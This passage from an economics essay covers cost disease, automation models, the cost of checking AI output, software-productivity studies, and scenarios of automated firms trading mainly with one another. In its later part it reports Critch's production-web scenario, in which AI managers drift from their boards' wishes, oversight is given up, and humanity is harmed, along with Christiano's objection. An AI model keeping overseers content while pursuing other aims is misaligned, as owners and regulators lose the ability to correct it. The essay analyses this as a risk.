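An elasticity of substitution of 2 looks far too high for nursing and furniture, since people can't replace one with the other. It is more plausible for a human maths tutor and a tutoring program. Broad categories such as food, housing and health tend to be poor substitutes for one another, while products within a category can be good ones. Cheap AI tutoring could therefore take most of human tutors' business even as education's share of total spending fell.

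In the table, jobs follow spending only because people do all the work. If machines made all the furniture, the sector would employ nobody, whatever its share of spending.

A sector's falling share is also weak evidence that the sector no longer matters. Coey (2025) warns against concluding from cost disease that AI will change little, because a productive sector's share falls when its output has become abundant and cheap. The town with an elasticity of 0.5 is much better off, with far more furniture and somewhat more care, even though three-quarters of its workers now do a job whose productivity has not changed.

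### What people buy as they get richer

The table leaves out the effect of income on tastes. As families get richer, they spend a smaller fraction of their money on food, even when food prices stay the same, and a larger fraction on things like holidays and health care.

Suppose the town's real income roughly doubles, and that this raises spending on care by half relative to spending on furniture. With an elasticity of 0.5, furniture's share then falls to 17%, compared with 24% without this income effect. If the extra income instead shifted spending toward furniture to the same degree, furniture's share would be 32%. The share falls in both cases, but it could rise if higher incomes shifted spending toward the automated good strongly enough.

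Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated the effects of income and prices in *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects* (2021), using household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. They attributed most of the movement between agriculture, manufacturing and services within countries to rising incomes. Much of the shift in spending towards services would therefore have happened even if goods hadn't become cheaper, so the shift alone doesn't justify the common inference that goods and services are poor substitutes. The large role of income also makes forecasting harder, because nobody has observed what people would buy if they were ten times as rich.

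### How uneven productivity affects growth

Growth in total output is roughly an average of growth in each sector, weighted by its share of spending. If productivity rises by 5% a year in furniture and 1% in care, and spending is split equally between them, the town's output per worker grows by 3% a year. Once furniture's share has fallen to 24%, growth is only about 2%, because furniture has less weight in the average, even though productivity in each sector is still rising as fast as before.

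Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, modelled where this process leads when sectors differ only in how fast their productivity grows. If the elasticity (σ) is below one, people who make consumer goods gradually move to the sector with the slowest productivity growth, until no other sector employs a significant number of them. The ratio of jobs in two sectors changes each year by (1 − σ) times the gap in their productivity growth. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a gap of 4 percentage points, that is 2% a year, so the ratio of furniture jobs to care jobs would halve in about 35 years.

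Total output can still grow steadily while this happens. According to an earlier version, *Balanced Growth with Structural Change* (2004), this requires that goods be poor substitutes and that the elasticity describing people's willingness to postpone consumption equal one, so that changes in relative prices don't alter how much they save. Output grows steadily when measured in units of manufactured goods, which is compatible with the slowdown in the town, where each sector is weighted by what people spend on it.

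The sector that makes machines is an exception to the general trend. Other firms need machines to expand, so a steady share of workers keeps making them, even as the share making the sector's consumer goods shrinks. For this reason, chip makers might remain a large part of an automated economy even if the consumer goods that chips help produce became very cheap.

### Automation as a race

In the town, some workers simply became more productive. Automation also moves tasks from people to machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled this by assuming that output requires many tasks, each of which either workers or machines perform, and that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K the quantity of machines and L the number of workers, then with an elasticity of 0.5

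income from machines ÷ income from labour = [β / (1 − β)]² ÷ (K / L).

Automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, but building more machines lowers it, because the prices of their products fall faster than the quantity people buy rises.

Suppose machines do half the tasks and K/L is 2. The ratio of machine income to labour income is then 1 to 2, so the machines' share of income is a third. If the number of machines doubles, output rises by 20% but the machines' share falls to a fifth. To bring it back to a third, machines would have to take over another 9% of all tasks, bringing their total to about 59%. Output would then be 46% higher than at the start.

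Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the economy approaches full automation without ever reaching it. Growth is steady, and labour keeps about two-thirds of income even though people do less and less of the work. Sectors automated early, such as farming, keep shrinking as a share of GDP. Automated sectors as a group hold their share only because newly automated ones keep joining them.

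The result depends on how fast automation proceeds. If machines took over tasks more quickly, their share of income would rise, and Aghion and colleagues say economists do not know enough to predict the rate. But the model does show that labour's share of income can stay high even when nearly every task is automated.

### When the hardest tasks hold back growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure the race. They call tasks "weak links" when output depends heavily on whichever is scarcest. A hospital with unlimited scans but one surgeon can still perform only so many operations. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and ask what would happen if some tasks became free and unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

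[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%, or by 2% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all the work that people could do remotely on a computer at a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of that work would raise output by just under a fifth, or more than triple it if the elasticity were 0.75.

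These figures are low partly because the calculation leaves the amount of all other work unchanged. Accountants and programmers whose work was automated would presumably look for other work. If all of them could move into the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone else, output in the second case would rise by about 78%, even with an elasticity of 0.3. Most people could not switch so easily, so the real gain would lie in between.

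Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. They calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, because better machines would have kept improving the same limited set of tasks.

The weakest part of the study is how they counted automated tasks. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when each one was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". On their main estimate, machines have improved at given tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT reported.

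They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere start to improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on Jones's presentation of the work, gives 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario. The post itself predicts at least 30% by then, because its author expects automation to arrive sooner. The past record of automation can't settle this disagreement, which is mainly about the speed of AI progress.

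The long-run split of income between workers and owners of machines depends on the last few tasks that need people. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for decades, such as calming a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. If 3% of tasks always need people, automated products eventually become so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people who do those tasks. If machines can do every task, all income eventually goes to their owners. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never disappears, the split settles near today's.

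In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so we could infer little from the growth figures for 2026, or even 2060, about whether nurses or data centres will end up with most of the income. Relatedly, Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

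### When computing power can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the assumption that Jones and Tonetti leave open. He supposes that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, for some finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

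He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. His examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work, which for him includes crafts, hospitality and design, can stay the same size without becoming ever more expensive.

Restrepo proves that AI eventually does all bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If people alone did some of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using computers for it became worthwhile. Once AI takes part in all bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power.

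When a machine can do a worker's job, her wage can't rise above the cost of the computing power the machine would use. If a machine can run a warehouse for £200 of computing a day, no employer will pay a human manager more than £200 a day, however rich the economy becomes. Wages stay above zero because employing a person saves that computing power, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as the economy grows.

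Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion people would have about 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers. If computing power doubled every year, it would take about sixteen years to catch up. People's share of income could then be at most a half, and ten more doublings would lower that limit to 0.1%. Brains and computers are hard to compare, and a job may need much less computing than a whole brain, so the timing means little. The calculation mainly shows how quickly people's share would fall once computing overtakes them.

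This conclusion holds even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links limit growth only while people have to perform them, and the model's full-automation case gives much the same result as Restrepo's. Which account applies depends on whether AI can do the hardest tasks at a finite cost, and how soon.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If total wages fell below that level, a group of workers could leave and produce as they used to. He accepts that this argument fails if those workers would have to compete with AI-run firms for land or energy. That seems a serious gap, since farming and manufacturing already need both.

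The automated part of such an economy would also include more than data centres. Health care, for example, could grow as a sector while its jobs disappeared. If computers ran the hospitals, people's spending there would still count as health care, but the income would go to whoever owned the computers.

### Demand for human contact

Some people expect sectors that sell human contact, such as care, teaching, therapy and live performance, to survive because customers want a person. Chess gives this view some support, since computers have played better than any human for decades but people still follow human champions. Music gives it less support. Live concerts survived recording, but when films acquired soundtracks in the late 1920s, thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs. Audiences wanted music with their films but did not much mind whether it was live.

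Restrepo doubts that a preference for dealing with humans will keep much work from being automated. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. He accepts that people may keep working in hospitality and live performance, because copying that work might take more computing power than it is worth.

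Whether human work keeps its share of spending depends on how much customers will pay for human contact as they get richer. Suppose an AI therapist costs £30 an hour and clients would pay £20 more for a human, who can then charge up to £50. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the AI costs £3 and the human can charge up to £23. But if clients' incomes have also grown tenfold and they still pay only £20 extra, human therapy becomes a trivial part of their spending. For it to keep its share, the premium would have to grow with incomes, to about £200.

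A premium that rises like that would make human contact a bottleneck no computer could remove, which contradicts Restrepo's assumption that AI can do all work at a finite cost. So human contact will sustain a large part of the economy only if the preference for it becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Restaurants with waiters and private schools with small classes suggest that rich people pay for attention, but they are weak evidence of a premium for humans as such, because until recently nobody could buy that attention from a machine.

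### Public services

Governments pay for many of the services that automate slowly, so the size of these services depends on political decisions as well as demand. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled this for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. In their model, public services become relatively more expensive even if AI automates them as fast as other work, because wages rise and public services use more labour. If wages rose by 10%, a service whose costs are 80% labour would become about 2% more expensive relative to one whose costs are 60% labour.

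In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. If governments provide as many public services as people then want, the budget deficit widens by nearly 1% of output. Cost disease causes less than a tenth of that increase. The rest arises because automation moves income from labour to capital, which European countries tax less heavily. If governments instead hold services at their current level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output, and public services' share of the economy falls by about 2 percentage points.

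Cost disease is small in this scenario because automation affects only a few per cent of tasks, whereas the furniture makers became ten times as productive. The model also has only one type of public service. Bastani and colleagues cite research finding that AI has less potential to raise efficiency in Swedish welfare services than elsewhere, though the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022.

### The AI industry itself

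*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) assumes that people have to build AI, whereas most of these models leave out the labour needed to build machines. In its model, as AI improves, engineers leave other industries to produce it. Some of the workers it replaces also move into the AI industry, where they might check its output or prepare its training data. The AI industry employs more people, while pay falls in jobs that AI can do.

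In their model, if engineers and replaceable workers each account for half the cost of making AI, doubling the productivity of AI production quadruples engineers' wages relative to those of replaceable workers. The number of people in each group doesn't affect this ratio during the transition. Pay for nurses and managers, whom AI helps but doesn't replace, rises in line with GDP. These results depend on AI production continuing to need people. If AI systems built their successors, the industry could expand with hardly any employees, as in Restrepo's economy.

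Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, modelled how 163 industries in 49 countries and regions would change, starting from 2022 data, if only digital industries became more productive. The digital industries gained workers and produced more value added, contrary to what cost disease might suggest. Other firms switched to cheaper digital inputs, and services lost workers to digital industries in several countries.

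Cost disease concerns goods that are poor substitutes for one another, and a firm may be able to replace an office clerk with software more easily than a family can replace food with films. The simulation tests how an economy might respond to one change, and Dueñas and Mandel don't present it as a forecast. Total sales in the simulation also rose more than value added, partly because firms sold more to one another. Sales between firms can therefore make a sector look larger than its contribution to GDP, which matters when judging whether machines could become each other's main customers.

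### Separating the building boom from the use of AI

Over the past forty years, computers have spread to almost every workplace in the United States, but information technology's share of value added has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5%. Falling prices have offset most of the growth in use, which is consistent with the table if the elasticity is close to or below one. An AI boom could temporarily raise that share without contradicting this pattern, because AI systems have to be built before they can be used.

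A data centre adds to GDP while builders work on it, whether or not anyone later uses it productively. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated from official statistics in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of that year, although it made up about 4% of GDP. That category also includes ordinary office computers and business software, and some of the labour, money and electricity that went into data centres would otherwise have gone into something else, so the figure doesn't measure how much growth data centres caused.

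Imports are a larger problem. Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP excludes imports, so only $4 billion counts as American output. Counting investment alone would overstate AI's contribution to GDP by $6 billion.

Growth also depends on how much construction spending changes from year to year. If companies spend $50 billion on data centres one year and $100 billion the next, the increase adds to growth. If they spend $100 billion again in the third year, construction adds nothing to growth. A fall to $80 billion would reduce growth, perhaps in the same year that offices started to benefit from the computers.

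The effects of using AI should appear in the output per hour, prices and employment of the firms that buy it. Forecasts of these effects differed widely in 2024. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices, estimated 0.7. Both estimates predate AI agents that can work for hours on their own.

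National growth is a rough check on the faster scenarios. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on the computer industry, income per person grows by 4.2% a year from the start. The US economy grew by 2.8% in 2024, or by about 2% per person, so machines in general were not yet improving at the pace the simulation assumes. A later acceleration would be evidence for the faster scenario only if it continued after data-centre spending levelled off.

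Employment in one sector can fall without total employment falling. Dueñas and Mandel cite research on industrial robots in the United States and Germany. In some American towns and cities, robots reduced employment and wages. In Germany, robots displaced manufacturing workers, but growth in service jobs made up for it. A count of manufacturing jobs alone would have shown a loss in both countries but not the growth in German service jobs.

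## Does automation shift activity towards what can be measured?

The town knew how much furniture and home care it was buying, but buyers may know much less about reports, code and advice that AI systems produce faster than anyone can read them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that machines first take over work with measurable results, and that people's capacity to check results then limits how much of this work is useful. The goal here is to benefit the people who use the work, and the proxies are counts and scores, such as lines of code written or tests passed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker moved his effort to whatever earned a bonus, and a whole economy might similarly shift towards activity that can be counted.

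### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues think automation depends more on whether work can be measured than on how much skill it takes, whereas economists used to expect machines to take over routine work and leave skilled work to people. For example, preparing a complicated tax return takes years of training, but an AI system can learn from past returns if records show which ones were right.

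They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is

cost of checking = w × t / S,

where w is the checker's pay, t is the time until a mistake would show, and S is the checker's experience. A program that won't run reveals its mistake within seconds, while a bad investment may take years. The whole delay counts as a cost because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until then.

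A firm automates a task if a machine costs less than a worker, and checks the result if the cost of checking is within the firm's checking budget. Suppose a worker costs £100 for each job below, and the firm will pay up to £30 to check it.

| Job | Cost by machine | Cost of checking | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a menu | £1 | £5 | Safe industrial |
| Planning a pension | £5 | £400 | Runaway risk |
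| Plastering a wall | £300 | £5 | Human artisan |
| Settling a family dispute | £500 | £400 | Pure tacit |

If machines become a hundred times cheaper, they take over all four jobs, but people can still afford to check only two. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply enough minus the share that people can afford to check. In the example, the gap rises from zero to a half. It started at zero only because plastering, which was easy to check but too expensive to automate, cancelled out the pension plans, which were automated but unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk depends on the share of tasks that machines do and nobody can afford to check. Here, that share rises from a quarter to a half.

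Cheaper machines do not by themselves reduce the amount of work people can check. The gloomier predictions depend on people losing experience. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, and if machines do that work, fewer juniors become experts. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at

S = (time on routine work + time on practice) / d,

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If d is 10% a year, accountants who spend 60% of their time on routine work reach a level of 6. If automation cuts that to 10%, they reach only 1, and each check costs six times as much. Spending another 30% of their time on simulated cases would bring them back to 4. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data.

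This calculation holds pay constant. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues assume that pay rises faster than experience, which makes experienced checkers more expensive per check. Under that assumption, a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. They don't estimate how pay and experience are related, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

### A hollow or an augmented economy

Catalini and colleagues contrast two outcomes. In the "hollow economy", activity soars while people lose the ability to tell whether it serves them. In the "augmented economy", better monitoring tools, simulated training and legal liability let checking keep up with production. They measure the wasted work as

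waste = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of AI labour, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the AI systems follow people's intentions. With 1,000 units of AI labour, s at 0.6 and τ at 0.9, waste is 40 units.

The equations also assume that unverified work adds nothing to output, even if it is correct. This is too strict, because a good translation is useful even if nobody checked it. The prose describes GDP soaring because of unverified work, but the equations exclude that work from output, so the hollow economy is more a scenario than a result of the model.

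Checking is also scarce partly because of how Catalini and colleagues define it. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a standard test on a program, they count it as measurable work rather than human verification. They warn that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the systems they review. If an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of its work, a reviewer that misses a fifth of those mistakes lets through 2% of the work with a fault. A reviewer that misses four-fifths, because it makes the same mistakes itself, lets through 8%. Catalini and colleagues assume that the errors overlap heavily, but how much they do is an empirical question.

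### When checking becomes the expensive part

Suppose a surveyor's report costs £80 to write and £20 to check. If AI cuts the cost of writing by 90%, a checked report costs £28, and checking makes up 71% of the cost instead of 20%. This is another example of cost disease, which raises checking's share only if writing and checking are poor substitutes. Catalini and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of one between measurable and non-measurable labour, which would keep each one's share of labour costs constant. Their forecast that value will move to checking therefore requires a lower elasticity than they assume.

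They expect the price of measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing. In medicine or structural engineering, buyers would pay mainly for somebody to check the machine's answer and accept liability if it is wrong. Spending would also move to goods whose value depends on scarcity or human involvement, such as live theatre.

Their argument adds to the theory of cost disease the point that a buyer can skip the check without noticing any difference. A family that gives up home care knows at once that nobody has come, but if it buys an unchecked report for £8, the document looks the same as the checked one for £28.

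Suppose one report in five has a fault that does £200 of damage, and that checking a report costs £20 and finds every fault. Checking then prevents an average of £40 of damage per report. If the surveying firm has to pay for all the damage, it will check. If it pays for only a quarter, its expected loss is £10 per report, so it won't check, and checking's share of spending falls to zero. The firm will check only if it pays for at least half the damage. The same technology can therefore make checking a large sector or eliminate it, depending on who bears the losses.

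Unchecked work can also count as growth. If a household buys a faulty report for £8 and spends £200 repairing the damage, GDP includes £208 of consumption, although the household would have been better off without the report. Faulty work sold to businesses distorts GDP less, because GDP excludes most of what firms buy from one another and repairs reduce the buyers' profits. Statisticians generally value software that a company writes for itself at its production cost, so ten times as much code does not mean ten times as much measured output.

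### From writing code to releasing software

Software offers the best test because developers' tools record each stage of production. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the main program, and a release is a version packaged for users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

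| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The combined effects of the three tools give the headline figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The comparison is slightly unfair because autonomous agents cannot publish releases themselves, so they add only to the commit figure. Excluding them still leaves a large gap, with commits up 145% and releases up 30%.

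The averages also give a developer who makes one commit a week as much weight as one who makes twenty. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, so the total amount of code grew by less than the average increase. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at the adoption of two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the result.

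Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human work at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what one stage passes on and human effort at the next. By their formula, autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code leads to 30% more commits and 9% more releases, close to the observed figures. The formula also predicts that unlimited free code would add less than half a percentage point to that 9%. But they fitted it to only five figures, and it assumes that developers don't use the time they save to do more work at later stages. Agents raised pull requests by more than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with that stage, so the bottleneck may move as tools improve.

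*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found an even weaker link between AI-written code and developers' output. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI-written code may have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly stable. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

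They conclude that the extra apps did not even give users a better choice, but these figures don't show that. If monthly launches doubled from 45,000 to 90,000 while the share of apps rated by at least ten people fell from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps would still rise from 9,450 to 12,600. Some users may have found apps that suited them better, even though total use stayed the same. Ratings also don't cover software that people build for themselves or their employers.

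### A company that doubled its count

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that made a proxy its target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, according to records for 802 developers. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers attribute an increase of about 50% to AI.

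Engineers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but pull requests became larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of gaming, though the increase in size may partly reflect the tendency of AI tools to write longer code for the same job. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

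Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the work than people did. But engineers did not have to undo or fix a larger share of merged changes.

If the share of changes that engineers undo stays flat, obvious faults have probably not become more common per change. But the total still grows with the number of changes. At a rate of 2%, going from 1,000 changes to 2,000 raises the number undone from 20 to 40. Engineers also undo only the changes they know are faulty, and quicker reviews may find fewer faults. A poor design that makes the program hard to alter might not cause trouble for years.

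The company's response is also weak evidence that human checking will become more valuable. Demand for checking rose, but the company met it largely with software and quicker approvals.

Other evidence on review is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in projects at 224 organisations, people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests about 8 percentage points less often than other pull requests. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how colleagues treat AI-assisted work. Review was rarest for contributors who ran fleets of agents. In projects active throughout the period, about 40% of their pull requests were reviewed,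 but the figure had been only about 50% for the same group before such agents were in use.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than human ones, although they merged faster. The extra comments may not mean more human attention, since automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

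### Other explanations, and how to test them

Delay could partly explain why gains in finished software are smaller than gains in code. The effect of supervised agents on releases built up gradually, and new apps may need more than three months to find users. Researchers disagree about why gains grow. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models, because output among early users of Claude Code jumped after a new model appeared. In the study by He and colleagues, gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, but the researchers couldn't separate the effects of successive models. If delay is the main cause, releases and use should catch up with code output among people who adopted the tools in 2025.

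Human bottlenecks are another possible cause, and the doubled load on reviewers supports this explanation. If they are the main cause, companies that add reviewers or testers should release more software from the same amount of code.

New apps may also be as good as earlier ones but harder to find, because people's attention has not grown with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell this apart from a fall in quality. An app store could distinguish the two by showing randomly chosen new apps prominently in search results and recording how many users still had them three months later.

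None of these explanations requires unverified output to displace useful output. To show displacement, researchers would need evidence that the extra code reduced the amount of useful software people got. In an app store, new apps would have to draw users away from established ones and then disappoint them, leaving fewer people with an app they kept using. In a company, reviewing and repairing AI-written code would have to take so much time that customers received fewer working features.

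A company could test this by randomly splitting its teams into two groups, with people reviewing AI-written code changes thoroughly in one group and lightly in the other. After two years, it could compare the groups' failures, repair hours and number of new features that customers used. If the teams with light reviews merged more code but delivered fewer features that customers used, unverified work would be displacing useful work.

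The software data do not show this so far. Releases have risen, and the company's failure rate has stayed flat. The most worrying figures come from Google's store for Chrome browser extensions, where downloads of new extensions fell rapidly as their number grew, but that fall began before coding agents were widely used.

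## Could automated firms come to produce mainly for one another?

Firms already sell much of what they make to other firms. A mill sells flour to a bakery, for example, but the flour ends up in bread that people want. Some writers on AI fear that automated firms could go on mining, building and trading for one another with little benefit to anyone. The goal here is benefit to people at large, and the proxy is production, or the growth of firms' capital. Whether such an economy could form depends mostly on how much growth a firm gives up by serving people, and on whether people still own the firms in more than name.

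### The ascended economy

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described an early version of this scenario in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive children to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each change raises its profit. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the company switches to making batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every step is an ordinary business decision, but by the end hardly anything in the company reflects what a person wants.

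Alexander also describes a smaller loop. One company makes mining robots from steel, another uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. The two could expand for ever without a customer outside the loop.

He doubted that such loops would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next sold to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. He also expected people to remain the "stockholders of last resort", because even a company owned by other companies ultimately has human investors.

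Alexander's main worry was that small errors could build up along a chain of suppliers. If each of a hundred suppliers served 99% of its customer's purpose, the last would serve only about 37% of the original one. This assumes errors never cancel out. In practice, a buyer who receives the wrong goods usually complains, which limits the drift. Alexander also gave a real example of an accidental loop, which ended harmlessly. Two pricing programs on Amazon each set the price of a book about fly genetics based on the other's price, and drove it above $20 million before anyone noticed.

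### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, set out a fuller story in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software companies selling a management assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistant can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

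In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms make deals faster than the rest and trade increasingly with one another. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and power, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can make everything they need, and Critch calls this network the production web. One of its firms develops an engineering assistant that improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of the web's workers, who retire on generous terms.

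At this stage people do well, because the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. But the firms now aim, roughly, to produce as much as possible, because their software learned from the practices that succeeded during the early boom. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records they can follow. Board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Competition law is little help, because its test is whether consumers are worse off, and goods have never been cheaper.

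By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. The firms no longer have to please people, so less and less of their output benefits anyone. Eventually the web uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the web's firms and grow rich until stricter countries relax their own. He calls the common pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever people or machines carry out each step. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he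 catches up. Competitive pressure keeps the production web on course in the same way, so correcting one company or AI system would not stop it.

These variants make the early steps more believable, because several routes lead to heavy automation. They do less to explain why firms that sell cheap goods to people would later pursue production for its own sake.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what the people they work for want, questioned this step in the discussion under the essay. He argued that a firm whose AI managers were loyal to its shareholders would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to pay its shareholders. Competition explains why firms save and invest heavily, but not what anyone does with the proceeds. If farmland or oxygen ran short, loyal managers would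 work as hard to secure it for their shareholders as they did to secure electricity for their factories.

Critch replied that boards would give up oversight to keep pace with competitors. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but none wants its own company to be the only one that does.

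Christiano thought a manager that keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants is clearly misaligned, and that this is exactly what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, and expected each concession to weaken it a little. They disagreed partly about the meaning of "alignment", but also about the remedy. Christiano wanted researchers to focus on making AI systems loyal. Critch thought companies would work on that anyway, and that too few people were studying how rival firms and countries could agree to slow down.

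Another participant asked why loyal AI managers would not arrange such an agreement themselves, since each could see where the race was heading and would have an owner who wanted to stop it. Critch pointed out that competition law forbids many agreements between rivals. Such agreements can also break down, as they did in the simulated vending contests.

Critch's other answer was that firms with no plan except to acquire more would outcompete firms with other purposes, especially early on. Christiano agreed that they would win, but only very slowly. His example was someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share would have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall would be nearer a third, which strengthens his argument.

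He also asked why firms devoted to production would cooperate especially well with one another. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival for free would lose business to firms that charged for theirs. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared aims bargain more easily than groups with complicated human ones. That may be true of some groups, but the firms in his story are competing for profit, and he gave no example of why they would sacrifice it for one another.

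### The cost of serving people

Suppose two equal firms each earn 20% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a tenth of its earnings to its owners and so grows at 18%. By the replicator rule, the full reinvestor holds 54% of their combined capital after ten years and 84% after a hundred. But the other firm's payouts also grow at 18% a year, so if they start at £2 million a year, they exceed £10 million a year after ten years.

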